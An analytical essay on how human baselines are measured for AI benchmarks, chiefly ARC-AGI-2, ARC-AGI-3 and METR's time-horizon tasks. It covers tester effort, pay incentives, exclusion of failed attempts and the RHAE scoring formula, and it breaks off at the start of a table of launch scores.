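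The lowest estimate, 53% or less, comes from a chart of how many people solved each task. Semi-private tasks had about 4.8 solvers on average, and Chollet and colleagues reported that about nine or ten people attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and by ten gives 48%.

This estimate is probably too low, because the figure of nine or ten testers per task seems to come from dividing attempts at test pairs by the number of tasks. The study recorded 13,405 attempts and tested 1,417 tasks, which gives 9.5. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs instead gives 7.3 attempts per pair, and 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 is 66%, the same as the repository's figure for the public evaluation tasks. The match could be partly luck, since semi-private tasks may have had more or fewer testers than the average candidate task. Still, an average in the sixties fits the published totals better than one near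 50%.

The human testing behind the 100% used a looser standard than model scoring does. A task advanced from human testing if two people each solved at least one of its test pairs, while a model must solve all of them to get full credit. The difference affects tasks with more than one test pair, which make up 45 of the 120 tasks in the public evaluation set, according to the count by Land (2026) in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. Chollet and colleagues also report a later check in which two independent testers "completed every task" in the three evaluation sets. If "completed" means that they solved every test pair, this check held humans to the same standard as models.

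### ARC-AGI-3: 145 wins in 342 plays

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. The designers kept 135. An environment qualified only if at least two people independently completed all its levels on a first run, meaning their only attempt at a game they had never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten people attempted each environment, but the totals give an average of about seven attempts per candidate. One reason may be that plays of 30 actions or fewer did not count as attempts.

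ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants and lists the plays and wins for each of the 25 public environments. These total 342 plays and 145 wins, a completion rate of 42%. The rate ranges from 2 of 14 in bp35 to 10 of 10 in r11l. Leaving out lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays, raises the overall rate to 45%, and so does giving every environment equal weight. There were only six environments in which more than half of the players won.

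Many of those who failed came close. In bp35, at least eight of the twelve losing players completed six or more of the nine levels, and in lf52, four players won and another four stopped one level short. Others never completed a level, including three of the ten players in ka59.

The 42% is probably too high for the benchmark as a whole, because it covers only the public environments. The foundation describes the private ones as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI". The launch comparison was between 100% for humans and 0.26% for a model, but the official model scores come from private environments, for which no human completion rate has been published.

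In *momom2's shortform*, the commenter momom2 objected that the ARC-AGI-3 paper does not analyse how many people solve each environment, and called the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. From the paper's graphs, momom2 roughly estimated average human performance at 40% to 80%. The table of plays and wins provides the missing data for the public environments. Its 42% is near the bottom of that range, but an average that counted completed levels would be higher because the 42% gives no credit for partial progress.

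### What two successes in ten can establish

Suppose that a share p of people can solve a task and that ten random people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

The rule reliably accepts tasks that half of people can solve and usually rejects tasks that one person in twenty can solve. Between those levels, acceptance depends largely on luck. For example, a task that one person in ten can solve has about a one in four chance of being accepted.

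Even when a task passes, the share of people who can solve it is uncertain. If exactly two of ten people solve it, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 3% to 56%, so the task may be solvable by most people or by almost nobody.

A task's chance of passing also depends on the number of testers. If 10% of people can solve it, the chance is 15% with seven testers, 42% with fourteen and 98% with 54. "At least two people solved it" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tried. The February 2026 version of the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which Land reproduces, has a misleading note beside the human panel: "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it". Only between two and ten people attempted each task. If 400 had, a task that only 1% of people can solve would have had a 91% chance of passing, so the evidence is much stronger than the note suggests.

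Selection adds to the problem. Suppose a designer builds 400 candidate tasks, half of which 50% of people can solve and half of which 10% can solve. The designer gives each task to ten testers, keeps those that at least two solve, and discards the rest. About 198 of the easier tasks and 53 of the harder ones will pass. The designer then reports that people can solve 100% of the benchmark, although only 10% of people can solve each of about a fifth of its tasks. Because the harder tasks needed at least two solvers to pass, the 53 that remain average 2.3 solvers out of ten. Their success rate therefore appears to be 23%, more than double the true rate.

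A designer who throws out every task that fails the rule will get a human score of 100%, however hard the original candidates were. The share of candidates that pass is more informative, because it shows how good the designers are at making tasks that people can solve. For ARC-AGI-3, 135 of 414 candidates (33%) made it into the benchmark, but the designers may have cut some of the others for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as resembling another environment.

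The ARC-AGI-3 designers also revised environments that failed and tested them again. They worked from replays of the failed plays, so many revisions probably made the environments easier. But even a revision that changed nothing would give an environment a second chance to pass by luck. With two rounds of testing, an environment that 10% of people can solve would pass at least once 46% of the time.

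Of the 25 public environments, only two have just the two winners the rule requires, and sixteen have five or more. Very few people may be able to win some of the environments near the minimum, but most of the 25 are clearly not that hard. Without similar figures for the private environments, it is impossible to say how many of those only just passed.

### What the rule is good for

The main defence of panel solvability is that it is meant to show only that some people without special training can solve a task. It is good evidence of that. The ARC-AGI-3 designers accepted a level only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 tries, so two complete wins by members of the public are very unlikely to be luck.

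LeGris and colleagues make a related distinction between performance and competence. Average performance depends on the pay, the time pressure and who signs up. They define competence as whether any person can in principle solve the problem, and they expect measurements of it to hold up better over time. A single success shows that a task can be solved, but failures are only weak evidence that it can't. Ten of the 800 tasks in their study went unsolved, but if ten people try a task and all fail, as many as 26% of people might still be able to solve it.

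ARC Prize's wording does not always distinguish performance from competence. In its account of the human data, it describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", with at least two winners per environment and typically five or more out of about ten. That is accurate for the public set. The launch announcement's phrase "Humans score 100%" is inaccurate because no tester achieved that result. Participants made about six counted attempts each, on average, out of hundreds of candidate environments. Even a player with a 95% chance of winning each of the 110 private environments would win all of them less than 1% of the time.

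### A panel against a single model

Critics of the 100% figure often argue that it compares a crowd with a single model. The crowd gets credit for a task if any two of its members solve it, while the model has to solve every task itself.

The objection is right about the arithmetic, and pooling results raises machine scores too. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, as Chollet and colleagues report. Applying the human rule to a single model would have a similar effect. A model that solves each task 20% of the time scores about 20% in one run, but it would pass 62% of the tasks if it had ten runs at each and needed two successes. Ten runs of one model are not quite equivalent to ten people, though, because people differ from one another in ways that repeated runs don't.

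At launch, however, pooling would not have closed the gap. The five scores for AI companies' models in the ARC-AGI-2 launch table add up to 5.3%. Even if no two of those models had solved the same task, together they would have solved about one task in nineteen, while the average person solved 60%. On ARC-AGI-3, the four models on the launch leaderboard scored 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%, so picking the best of the four on each environment could not have raised the score above 1.2%. That score also depends on the number of actions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 42% of plays that people won, but the 35-fold gap leaves a wide margin for the difference in scoring.

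Whether a panel is a fair target for a model depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The ARC-AGI-3 paper defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under that definition, a task that two people in ten can solve belongs on the test, and a general system should solve it. A system that failed such tasks and solved the rest would fall short of the definition, even though it could still do better than nearly everyone who took part.

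The meaning of the 100% human score began to matter in practice within a year of ARC-AGI-2's launch. In February 2026, a system built by Johan Land led the leaderboard with 72.9% on the semi-private set. That was 27 points below the human panel's score but 13 points above the average person's score in ARC Prize's launch table.

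## Should low-effort or unsuccessful testers be left out?

The 60% average for ARC-AGI-2 measures how a group of people performed in a supervised, paid session. Whether it also shows what they could do depends on how hard they tried, how well they understood the tasks and how much time they had. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied this distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people with machines. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of his argument, the way researchers administer a task can affect people and machines differently.

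A few unmotivated testers can lower an average a lot. Suppose engaged people solve 75% of tasks, but in a fifth of sessions the tester makes no effort and solves nothing. The average is then 0.8 × 75% = 60%. More generally, if engaged people solve a share c of the tasks and a share d of sessions involve no effort, the average is c(1 − d). An average of 60% therefore fits all of these cases:

| Sessions with no effort | What engaged people solve |
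|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 100% |

The average alone doesn't show which row is right. Low effort also changes which tasks get into a benchmark. For a task that 20% of engaged people can solve, the chance of finding at least two solvers among ten testers falls from 62% to 49% if a fifth of testers make no effort. Benchmark makers are therefore more likely to throw out a task that people can solve.

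About a sixth of the online workers whom LeGris and colleagues tested on ARC-AGI-1 solved none of the evaluation tasks they tried. If every worker had a 64% chance on each of five tasks, fewer than 1% would fail all five. Some of those who solved none left early and so had fewer chances, and others may have been trying but found the puzzles very hard. Still, the gap is difficult to explain without a sizeable group who were disengaged, confused or much weaker than the rest.

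### Why people score below their ability

Willing testers can also lose points by misreading the instructions or struggling with the software. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, watched recordings of 50 sessions in which professionals attempted software tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the professionals spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port.

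For questions about images, viewing conditions matter as well. Kang and colleagues varied two of them in HumanVQA: how long people saw the image, and whether they read the question before it appeared. Each of the 100 people in the main online study answered 240 questions, divided among all four combinations, and every question appeared in every combination. These were the results:

| | Image shown for 80 milliseconds | Image shown as long as the person wanted |
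|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people could take their time, but only 1.8 points when they saw the image briefly. On RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks, the gap between conditions reached 24.4 points. The questions and the kind of people tested stayed the same, so these differences came from the test procedure. Of the 101 benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues reviewed, only one mentions a time limit for its human testers, and only one gives the resolution of their screens.

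Even the best of the four conditions has limits, such as not letting people zoom in on small details. Three benchmarks that often depend on such details supplied 30% of all questions, but 76% of the questions that the stronger models answered correctly and most people got wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend this condition as a standard reference but warn against treating it as the human ceiling.

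Researchers met similar problems on earlier language benchmarks. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman measured people on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests. Their crowd workers were not experts and learned each test from brief instructions and 20 examples. The human score was 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model at the time. Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative because people with more training might do better. But they scored the majority answer of several workers, which hides individual lapses and gives a higher figure than one worker would typically get.

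In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Simone Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) criticised the human baselines behind later claims of "superhuman" models. They found that pay varied between tests and that some benchmark papers didn't report it, or said little about the workers and their instructions. They argued that beating poorly motivated workers doesn't show that a model has passed the best people can do. This is a sound objection to the word "superhuman", but it doesn't supply a corrected human score. To measure the effect of pay on scores, researchers would have to give the same test to similar people at different pay rates.

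### What the ARC-AGI pay schemes rewarded

ARC Prize paid testers generously by the standards of online studies. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The ARC-AGI-3 scheme was almost the same, at $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game won.

These schemes reward solving many tasks rather than trying hard on each one. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people solved about 16 test pairs per session on average. Some tasks had more than one pair, so the average bonus was at most about $80, or 90 cents per minute. If a tester stuck on a puzzle has a 30% chance of solving it with five more minutes of work, those minutes are worth $1.50 in expected pay. Spending them on new puzzles would earn around $4 at the average rate. A tester who wants to earn the most should leave the hard puzzle, and the data will then show a failure by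 someone who might have solved it.

On ARC-AGI-3, the bonus was small compared with the fee. Participants made about six counted attempts each, so at the public games' 42% completion rate, their bonuses would have averaged about $13. Someone who did nothing would still have received roughly nine tenths of a typical participant's pay. The scheme therefore gave people little financial reason to try, especially on the harder games. Curiosity or pride may well have motivated them more than the money.

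According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a "small subset" of participants cycled rapidly through the games with minimal engagement, often abandoning harder games to attempt more of the easier ones. The designers excluded these sessions from the analysis and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentives. That may be right for people who barely played, but those who dropped hard games for easier ones understood the incentive, since they were paid $5 per win.

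The workers in the ARC-AGI-1 study by LeGris and colleagues were paid differently. They received $10 for attempting five tasks, and another $1 if they solved one that the researchers picked at random. They could not swap a hard task for an easier one that paid more, but they had a different reason to hurry, because giving up let them finish sooner and go on to another job.

### Low effort or hard tasks?

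Benchmark makers can explain away any disappointing human score by blaming low effort. But people may have tried and been unable to do the tasks, or given a reasonable answer that wasn't in the answer key. ARC Prize lets test takers submit two answers per grid on ARC-AGI-2 partly because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous. If a task has two equally good answers and only one counts, a perfect solver with a single guess will be right half the time.

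The study by Ying and colleagues shows that low scores can come from the questions. Agreement with the official answers was only 45% on whether a remark was supportive, but 88% on simple ethical questions. The participants came from one pool and were paid the same $15 an hour, so differences in motivation are unlikely to explain so large a gap. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was officially labeled "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

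Time on task can help separate the explanations. On ARC-AGI-3, the median winning play lasted 8.1 minutes and the median losing play 5.9 minutes, although players weren't asked to wrap up until 20 minutes had passed. Most losing players stopped long before then, so giving up was a much more common reason for failure than running out of time. That doesn't show they were lazy, because someone who has no idea what a game's goal is may see little point in trying for another quarter of an hour. It isn't known how many would have won if they had continued.

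For ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the median time was 2.2 minutes for solved test pairs and 2.3 minutes for all attempts, so unsuccessful attempts were probably at least as long as successful ones. This counts against the idea that most failures came from people who glanced at a puzzle and moved on. But an "attempt" could be anything over five seconds, and a hard puzzle may take much longer than the two or three minutes people typically spent on it.

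Patterns within a session can also suggest why a tester failed. A tester who fails everything quickly is likely disengaged. One who quits hard tasks quickly but works steadily on easy ones seems more likely to be responding to pay, while a decline towards the end of the session suggests fatigue or time pressure. Chollet and colleagues report that most people on ARC-AGI-2 went through the tasks in order and occasionally returned to one they had not solved. People who solved more tasks per minute also tended to solve a larger share of those they attempted. If testers had differed mainly in how much they skipped hard tasks for money, we would expect the fastest earners to have failed a larger share of their attempts. So strategic skipping was probably not the main influence on the ARC-AGI-2 average, though it may have lowered it somewhat.

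The most direct test would be to recruit similar people, give them the same kind of tasks, and pay enough for each success to make persistence worthwhile. A large rise in scores would show that the original average understated ability. If scores hardly moved, the tasks would be hard or ambiguous for most people. Agreement between testers could help show which, because careful people would continue to disagree on a truly ambiguous question. When Kang and colleagues gave people more time and the question in advance, the share of questions with unanimous answers rose from 22% to 45%, so much of the earlier disagreement had come from the conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes no such retest, so the size of any effort effect in its data remains a guess.

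### Testers who answer with AI

Some testers submit answers that are not their own. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then used keystroke records and a text classifier to detect machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is an obvious task to give a chatbot, so the rate for coloured-grid puzzles could be quite different. Models have also become better and more widely used since 2023.

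Testers who copy answers from a model move the human average towards the model's score, so they lower it on a benchmark where models start near zero. Suppose people working alone solve 60% of the tasks and a fifth of the testers copy from a model that solves none. The average falls to 48%. If the model later solves 95% of the tasks and testers copy at the same rate, the average in a new study will be 67%. The "human" score will have risen 19 points even though people working alone still solve 60%.

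Supervision is the best protection, and ARC Prize tested people for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in person. METR recorded the screens and audio of the professionals who worked on its main set of tasks, and removed attempts in which they broke the rules by using AI tools. People were allowed to use AI in RE-Bench, a smaller set of long machine-learning research tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges that their scores may be too high as a result. Because their average score set the pass mark for models, inflated scores would make the standard for models stricter.

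### Counting only those who succeed

Removing poor sessions can also go too far. The extreme case is a human baseline that only includes people who succeeded, and METR's work on time horizons offers the best-documented example. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would be expected to complete half the time. METR gives a model many tasks, most of them from a collection called HCAST that covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits the curve

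P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the item response model described earlier, except that the difficulty of a task comes from people's working times. Any error in those times therefore passes into the models' scores. If every task really takes people 30% longer than METR thinks, every model's horizon is 30% longer too.

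*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the professionals METR hires to attempt its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They earn bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. The original study used 286 of about 460 attempts. It excluded failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside the study. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow runs than an ordinary average does.

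Suppose ten players try a game with a one-hour limit. Four finish, after 10, 15, 20 and 35 minutes. Another four give up after 22, 25, 30 and 40 minutes, and the last two are still playing when the hour ends. The geometric mean of the four successful times is 18 minutes, but calling this an 18-minute game is misleading because the other six players all spent longer than that without finishing.

Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can use the unfinished attempts. If a player stops after 25 minutes, we know that player would need more than 25 minutes to finish the game. In the example, 70% of players have not finished after 20 minutes. Three then give up, and one of the remaining four finishes at 35 minutes, so the estimated share still unfinished falls to 70% × ¾ = 52.5%. Nobody else finishes within the hour, so the estimated median time is more than 60 minutes, over three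 times the figure from successes alone.

This calculation assumes that the players who gave up were otherwise as likely to finish as those who continued. If they left because they were stuck, the true median time is even longer. The assumption is more reasonable if most of them were distracted or chasing other bonuses. Survival analysis makes better use of failures, but it doesn't show why people failed.

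*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR dropped them because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks they expected to pay more. Counting each of those failures as evidence of difficulty would make the tasks look harder than they are.

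But leaving them out biases the results towards short times, as the study also says. This makes people look faster than they are and models look worse by comparison. The bias is probably greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises the same doubt about averaging successful runs when people could drop tasks and mostly had to stop after eight hours. Under that limit, if a task takes most people ten hours, only unusually fast people can provide a time for it.

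METR (2026) agreed in January that its measured task lengths would increase if it treated a failed attempt of X hours as a sign that the task takes longer than X hours. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor raises every model's horizon by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Estimates of how fast models improve are therefore much more reliable than claims that a particular model matches a person on four-hour tasks.

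The trend could still be biased if METR's stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and asked METR for more.

### Other errors in the human times

Leaving out failures is one source of error in the task lengths, and some others work in the opposite direction. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual successful times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. With so much noise, the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose measured times were too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The corrections for noise and failures may therefore roughly cancel, or one may be several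 times the size of the other.

For the longest tasks, there are often no successful times to average. METR then uses an estimate by a researcher, who may consult an expert. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In the January 2026 version of its task set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so the difficulty of the tasks that matter most for strong models was mostly based on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set.

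Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. One possible reason is that human times include reading instructions and learning how to submit an answer. If this takes up half of a ten-minute task, the total time is a poor measure of how hard the actual work is.

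### What happens when every failure counts

METR also did the opposite, calculating a time horizon for its human testers in the same way as for models, with failures included. The result was about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because people had up to eight hours per task. METR considers this artificially low because of the pay scheme. Taken at face value, it would have meant in March 2025 that the best models would overtake professional programmers within seven months.

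*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model succeeds more often than METR's human testers did. By METR's usual measure, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it succeeded more often than the testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new measure gave 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years), compared with METR's own estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes.

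The huge number comes from extending two nearly parallel lines. If the log-odds of success are a − b log t, where a and b describe how good the test taker is on short tasks and how fast success declines on longer ones, the lines for the model and for people cross at

log t = (a_model − a_people) / (b_model − b_people).

As the two slopes become equal, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. The essay warns against taking the figure literally and shows that a plausible change in human effort would alter it drastically. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, beyond which it falls behind people, would drop from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes.

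### Joining different people's best runs

A baseline can exceed what any tester achieved, even if it counts only real results. Suppose ten players try a game with three levels, and the four who finish use the following numbers of actions:

| Player | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 70 | 150 |
| B | 45 | 25 | 90 | 160 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 40 | 165 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 100 | 240 |
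| Best on each level | 20 | 25 | 40 | 85 |

The best player needed 150 actions, but the composite in the last row has only 85. Some of that difference is luck. A player who happens to try the right key first will finish a level quickly, and the composite includes the lucky guesses of all the players. The composite total also gets lower as more people take part, since each new player might beat the record for one of the levels.

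ARC-AGI-3's designers calculate such a composite, which they call the best first-run playthrough. They use it as a reference point and compare it with the fewest actions that someone who already knows the game would need. The official baseline is less demanding because it uses a middling result on each level instead of the best one. But it counts only the people who completed the level, so those who got stuck there don't affect it.

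In the example, a model that needed 165 actions would match player C, who is third among both the four finishers and all ten players. The model is average or slightly worse compared with the finishers, but it still did better than seven of the ten players. These two comparisons differ more on later levels of a game, as more people drop out and those who remain become a more select group, although some of them may be slow but stubborn rather than efficient.

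### Excluding people by rule or by result

Testers who slept through a session should not count towards a human baseline, but a low score must not be the reason for excluding anyone. Suppose every tester has the same ability, makes the same effort and has a 60% chance of solving each of five tasks. By chance, 32% of them will solve two tasks or fewer. If the researchers mistake these low scores for low effort and remove those testers, the average will rise by 12 points to 72%, even though the remaining testers were only luckier.

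A sound exclusion rule uses something other than the test score. Kang and colleagues excluded anyone who failed more than two of eight attention checks, and 84 of the 100 people in the main online study passed all eight. A participant could find the image questions very hard and still pass the checks. In a separate part of the study with 34 people, they excluded one for clicking through. They also rejected people who did not finish in time. This rule is a little less neutral because slow people may also differ from fast ones in accuracy.

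Rules about time or activity are harder to judge when the task itself affects how long people play and how much they do. In ARC-AGI-3, a play counts as an attempt only if it has more than 30 actions and lasts less than 30 minutes. The lower limit removes people who barely touched the game, but also anyone who tried 25 sensible actions, understood nothing and left. A confusing game will produce more of these short plays, and excluding them will make it look easier. Read literally, the upper limit also excludes people who were still playing at the 30-minute cutoff, who can hardly be called low-effort testers.

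Excluding whole low-effort sessions is more open to doubt, because *ARC-AGI-3* does not report the number of such sessions or an exact criterion, and abandoning difficult games was part of the behaviour that led to exclusion. The exclusions have little effect on the benchmark's claim that people can solve every game, because two genuine wins still count however many other players gave up. They affect averages more. If the excluded sessions would have added one loss for every nine plays in the public results, including them would lower the completion rate from 42% to 38%.

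## How did ARC-AGI-3 turn human play into a score?

Two complete human wins show that people can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game, but ARC Prize also wanted to measure how quickly a model learns to play. A program that tries enough random moves may get through a level without understanding it. RHAE therefore compares the number of actions that models and people need.

ARC Prize used an early version of the score in a 2025 competition with three hidden games. This version divided the human action count on each level by the agent's. The results in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) show that even this simple ratio strongly favours efficiency. One entry finished twelve levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Another, which often crashed, finished a single level with 79 actions and scored 3.70%. In March 2026, sixteen days before the full benchmark came out, ARC Prize updated its software to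 square the ratio and give later levels more weight.

### From actions to a level score

An action is a turn in which the player sends a command that affects the game. Reasoning steps and tool calls inside the model don't count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. RHAE measures how much experience of a game the model needs, not the time or computing power it uses.

The human baseline for a level comes from the people who finished it on their first run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* ranks them by number of actions, fewest first, and takes the median. If the number of finishers is even, it takes the slower of the two in the middle, so the baseline is the third-best player out of four or five and the sixth-best out of ten. If h is this baseline and a is the model's number of actions, the score for a finished level is

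s = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. These are some typical values:

| Model's actions compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 115% (400% without the cap) |
| The same | 100% |
| 1.25 times as many | 64% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Three times as many | 11% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

The maximum level score depends on whether the ratio is capped before or after squaring, and the benchmark's documents are inconsistent about the order. The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula as min(1.15, h/a)², which caps the ratio first and allows a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The current documentation also gives 115%, and *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, reports that the official scorecards square first. The printed formula is probably left over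 from the launch, when the cap was 1.0 and the order made no difference.

A model needs about 7% fewer actions than the baseline to reach the maximum score under the correct formula, compared with 13% fewer under the printed one.

### From level scores to a game score

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In the game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If the score used total actions, taking 10% more actions on the sixth level would count as much as the whole first level.

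Each level is then weighted by its number, so the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. ARC Prize's reason is that early levels are easy and a player may get through them by luck, while later ones require an understanding of the game. The paper illustrates the weights with a five-level game, although its design rules require at least six levels. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 4.8% of the game's score and the last for 28.6%.

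Suppose a model finishes the first two levels of such a game, uses twice the baseline number of actions on both, and never finishes the third. Each finished level scores 25%, so the game score is

(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25) / 21 = 3.6%.

The model has completed a third of the levels. The following table shows how each step of the formula lowers the result.

| How one scores the same play | Result |
|---|---|
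| Share of levels finished | 33.3% |
| Ratio of human to model actions, all levels equal | 16.7% |
| Squared ratio, all levels equal | 8.3% |
| Squared ratio, later levels weighted more | 3.6% |

A second cap limits the score for the whole game to the weighted share of levels that the model finished. A model that finishes only the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or 71.4%, however well it plays them. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows the score, points out that a fast level can therefore make up for a slow one but not for an unsolved one. The final RHAE score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

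### The cutoff at five times the human count

Testing a frontier model on all the games could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. To limit the expense, ARC Prize stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. A finished level therefore scores at least (1/5)², or 4%.

The paper explains squaring with an example that could not occur in an official run. A person finishes a level in 10 actions, a model takes 100, and the model earns 1%. In an official run, ARC Prize would stop the model after 50 actions and it would score zero. The example can still occur when developers run the public games themselves. *Kepler* (2026) retracts an earlier claim by one agent's developers that no official cutoff existed. They had believed this because the server accepted a longer replay.

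At launch, the minimum may have been lower than 4%, because the paper described the cutoff in terms of what a person needs "on average" but took the baseline from the second-best player. If the average on some level was twice the second-best result, a model could use ten times the baseline and earn 1%. Since April, the cutoff and the baseline have both used the median.

Chollet has argued that the cutoff hardly changes the scores, because a level finished so slowly would earn almost nothing. That is true of the level itself, but a model has to finish each level to reach the next. If a model took six times as many actions as a human to work out the rules and would then have played well, it would lose the credit for every later level. The paper acknowledges that the cutoff may lower scores somewhat, but ARC Prize hasn't published runs without the cutoff that would show by how much.

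### The move from the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among about ten players. ARC Prize wanted a strong human result without relying on the single best one, which might be a fluke. On 14 April 2026, less than three weeks after launch, it changed the baseline to the median finisher's number of actions and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%.

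One reason was luck. According to ARC Prize, players in at least one level had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. Suppose a player can finish in 20 actions after a lucky start and 30 after an unlucky one. Two of ten players will probably get lucky and play well, which sets the second-best baseline at 20. A model that reasons perfectly but gets an unlucky start then takes 30 actions and scores 44%. With a median baseline of 28, it would score 87%.

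The other reason was consistency. ARC Prize noticed that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the old cap gave no extra credit for the fast levels. Under the new cap, a model that earns 115% on the first five levels of a six-level game can use 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%, compared with 89% under the old cap.

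After 14 April, an AI could score 100% without beating every level at or above the median human efficiency, because the higher cap was meant to allow for a weaker level. ARC Prize's explanation that a score of 100% means an AI met that standard on every level therefore doesn't quite fit the change.

The new baseline also changes less on hard levels than on easy ones. If only two or three of the ten players finish a level, the median finisher is the second-best player, so the baseline stays the same. If all ten finish, it moves from second place to sixth. A model therefore has to match a better player on some of the hardest levels than on the easiest, and the hardest levels usually carry the most weight.

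ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together would raise scores by about 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI. This can't be literally right for the models at launch, because it would have more than doubled the best score. A fixed number of points also describes the effect poorly, because a longer baseline multiplies the score of every finished level that is below the cap. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a study of agents on these games, compared the old and new baselines for the fifteen public games that ARC Prize replaced on the same day. Their combined length rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, and the average rise per game was 15.8%. After squaring, these increases would raise the score for the same play by roughly 24% to 34%. That is a gain of about 0.1 percentage points for a model scoring 0.4%, but it could be 10 points or more for a model scoring 40%.

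### Two sets of launch scores

Accounts of the launch give different results for the same four models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. These are the figures in the first version of the paper. The 0.26% for "frontier AI" in ARC Prize's announcement matches the score of GPT-5.4, which was not the best of the four. The revised paper lists higher scores overall:

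| Rank | March 2026 | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
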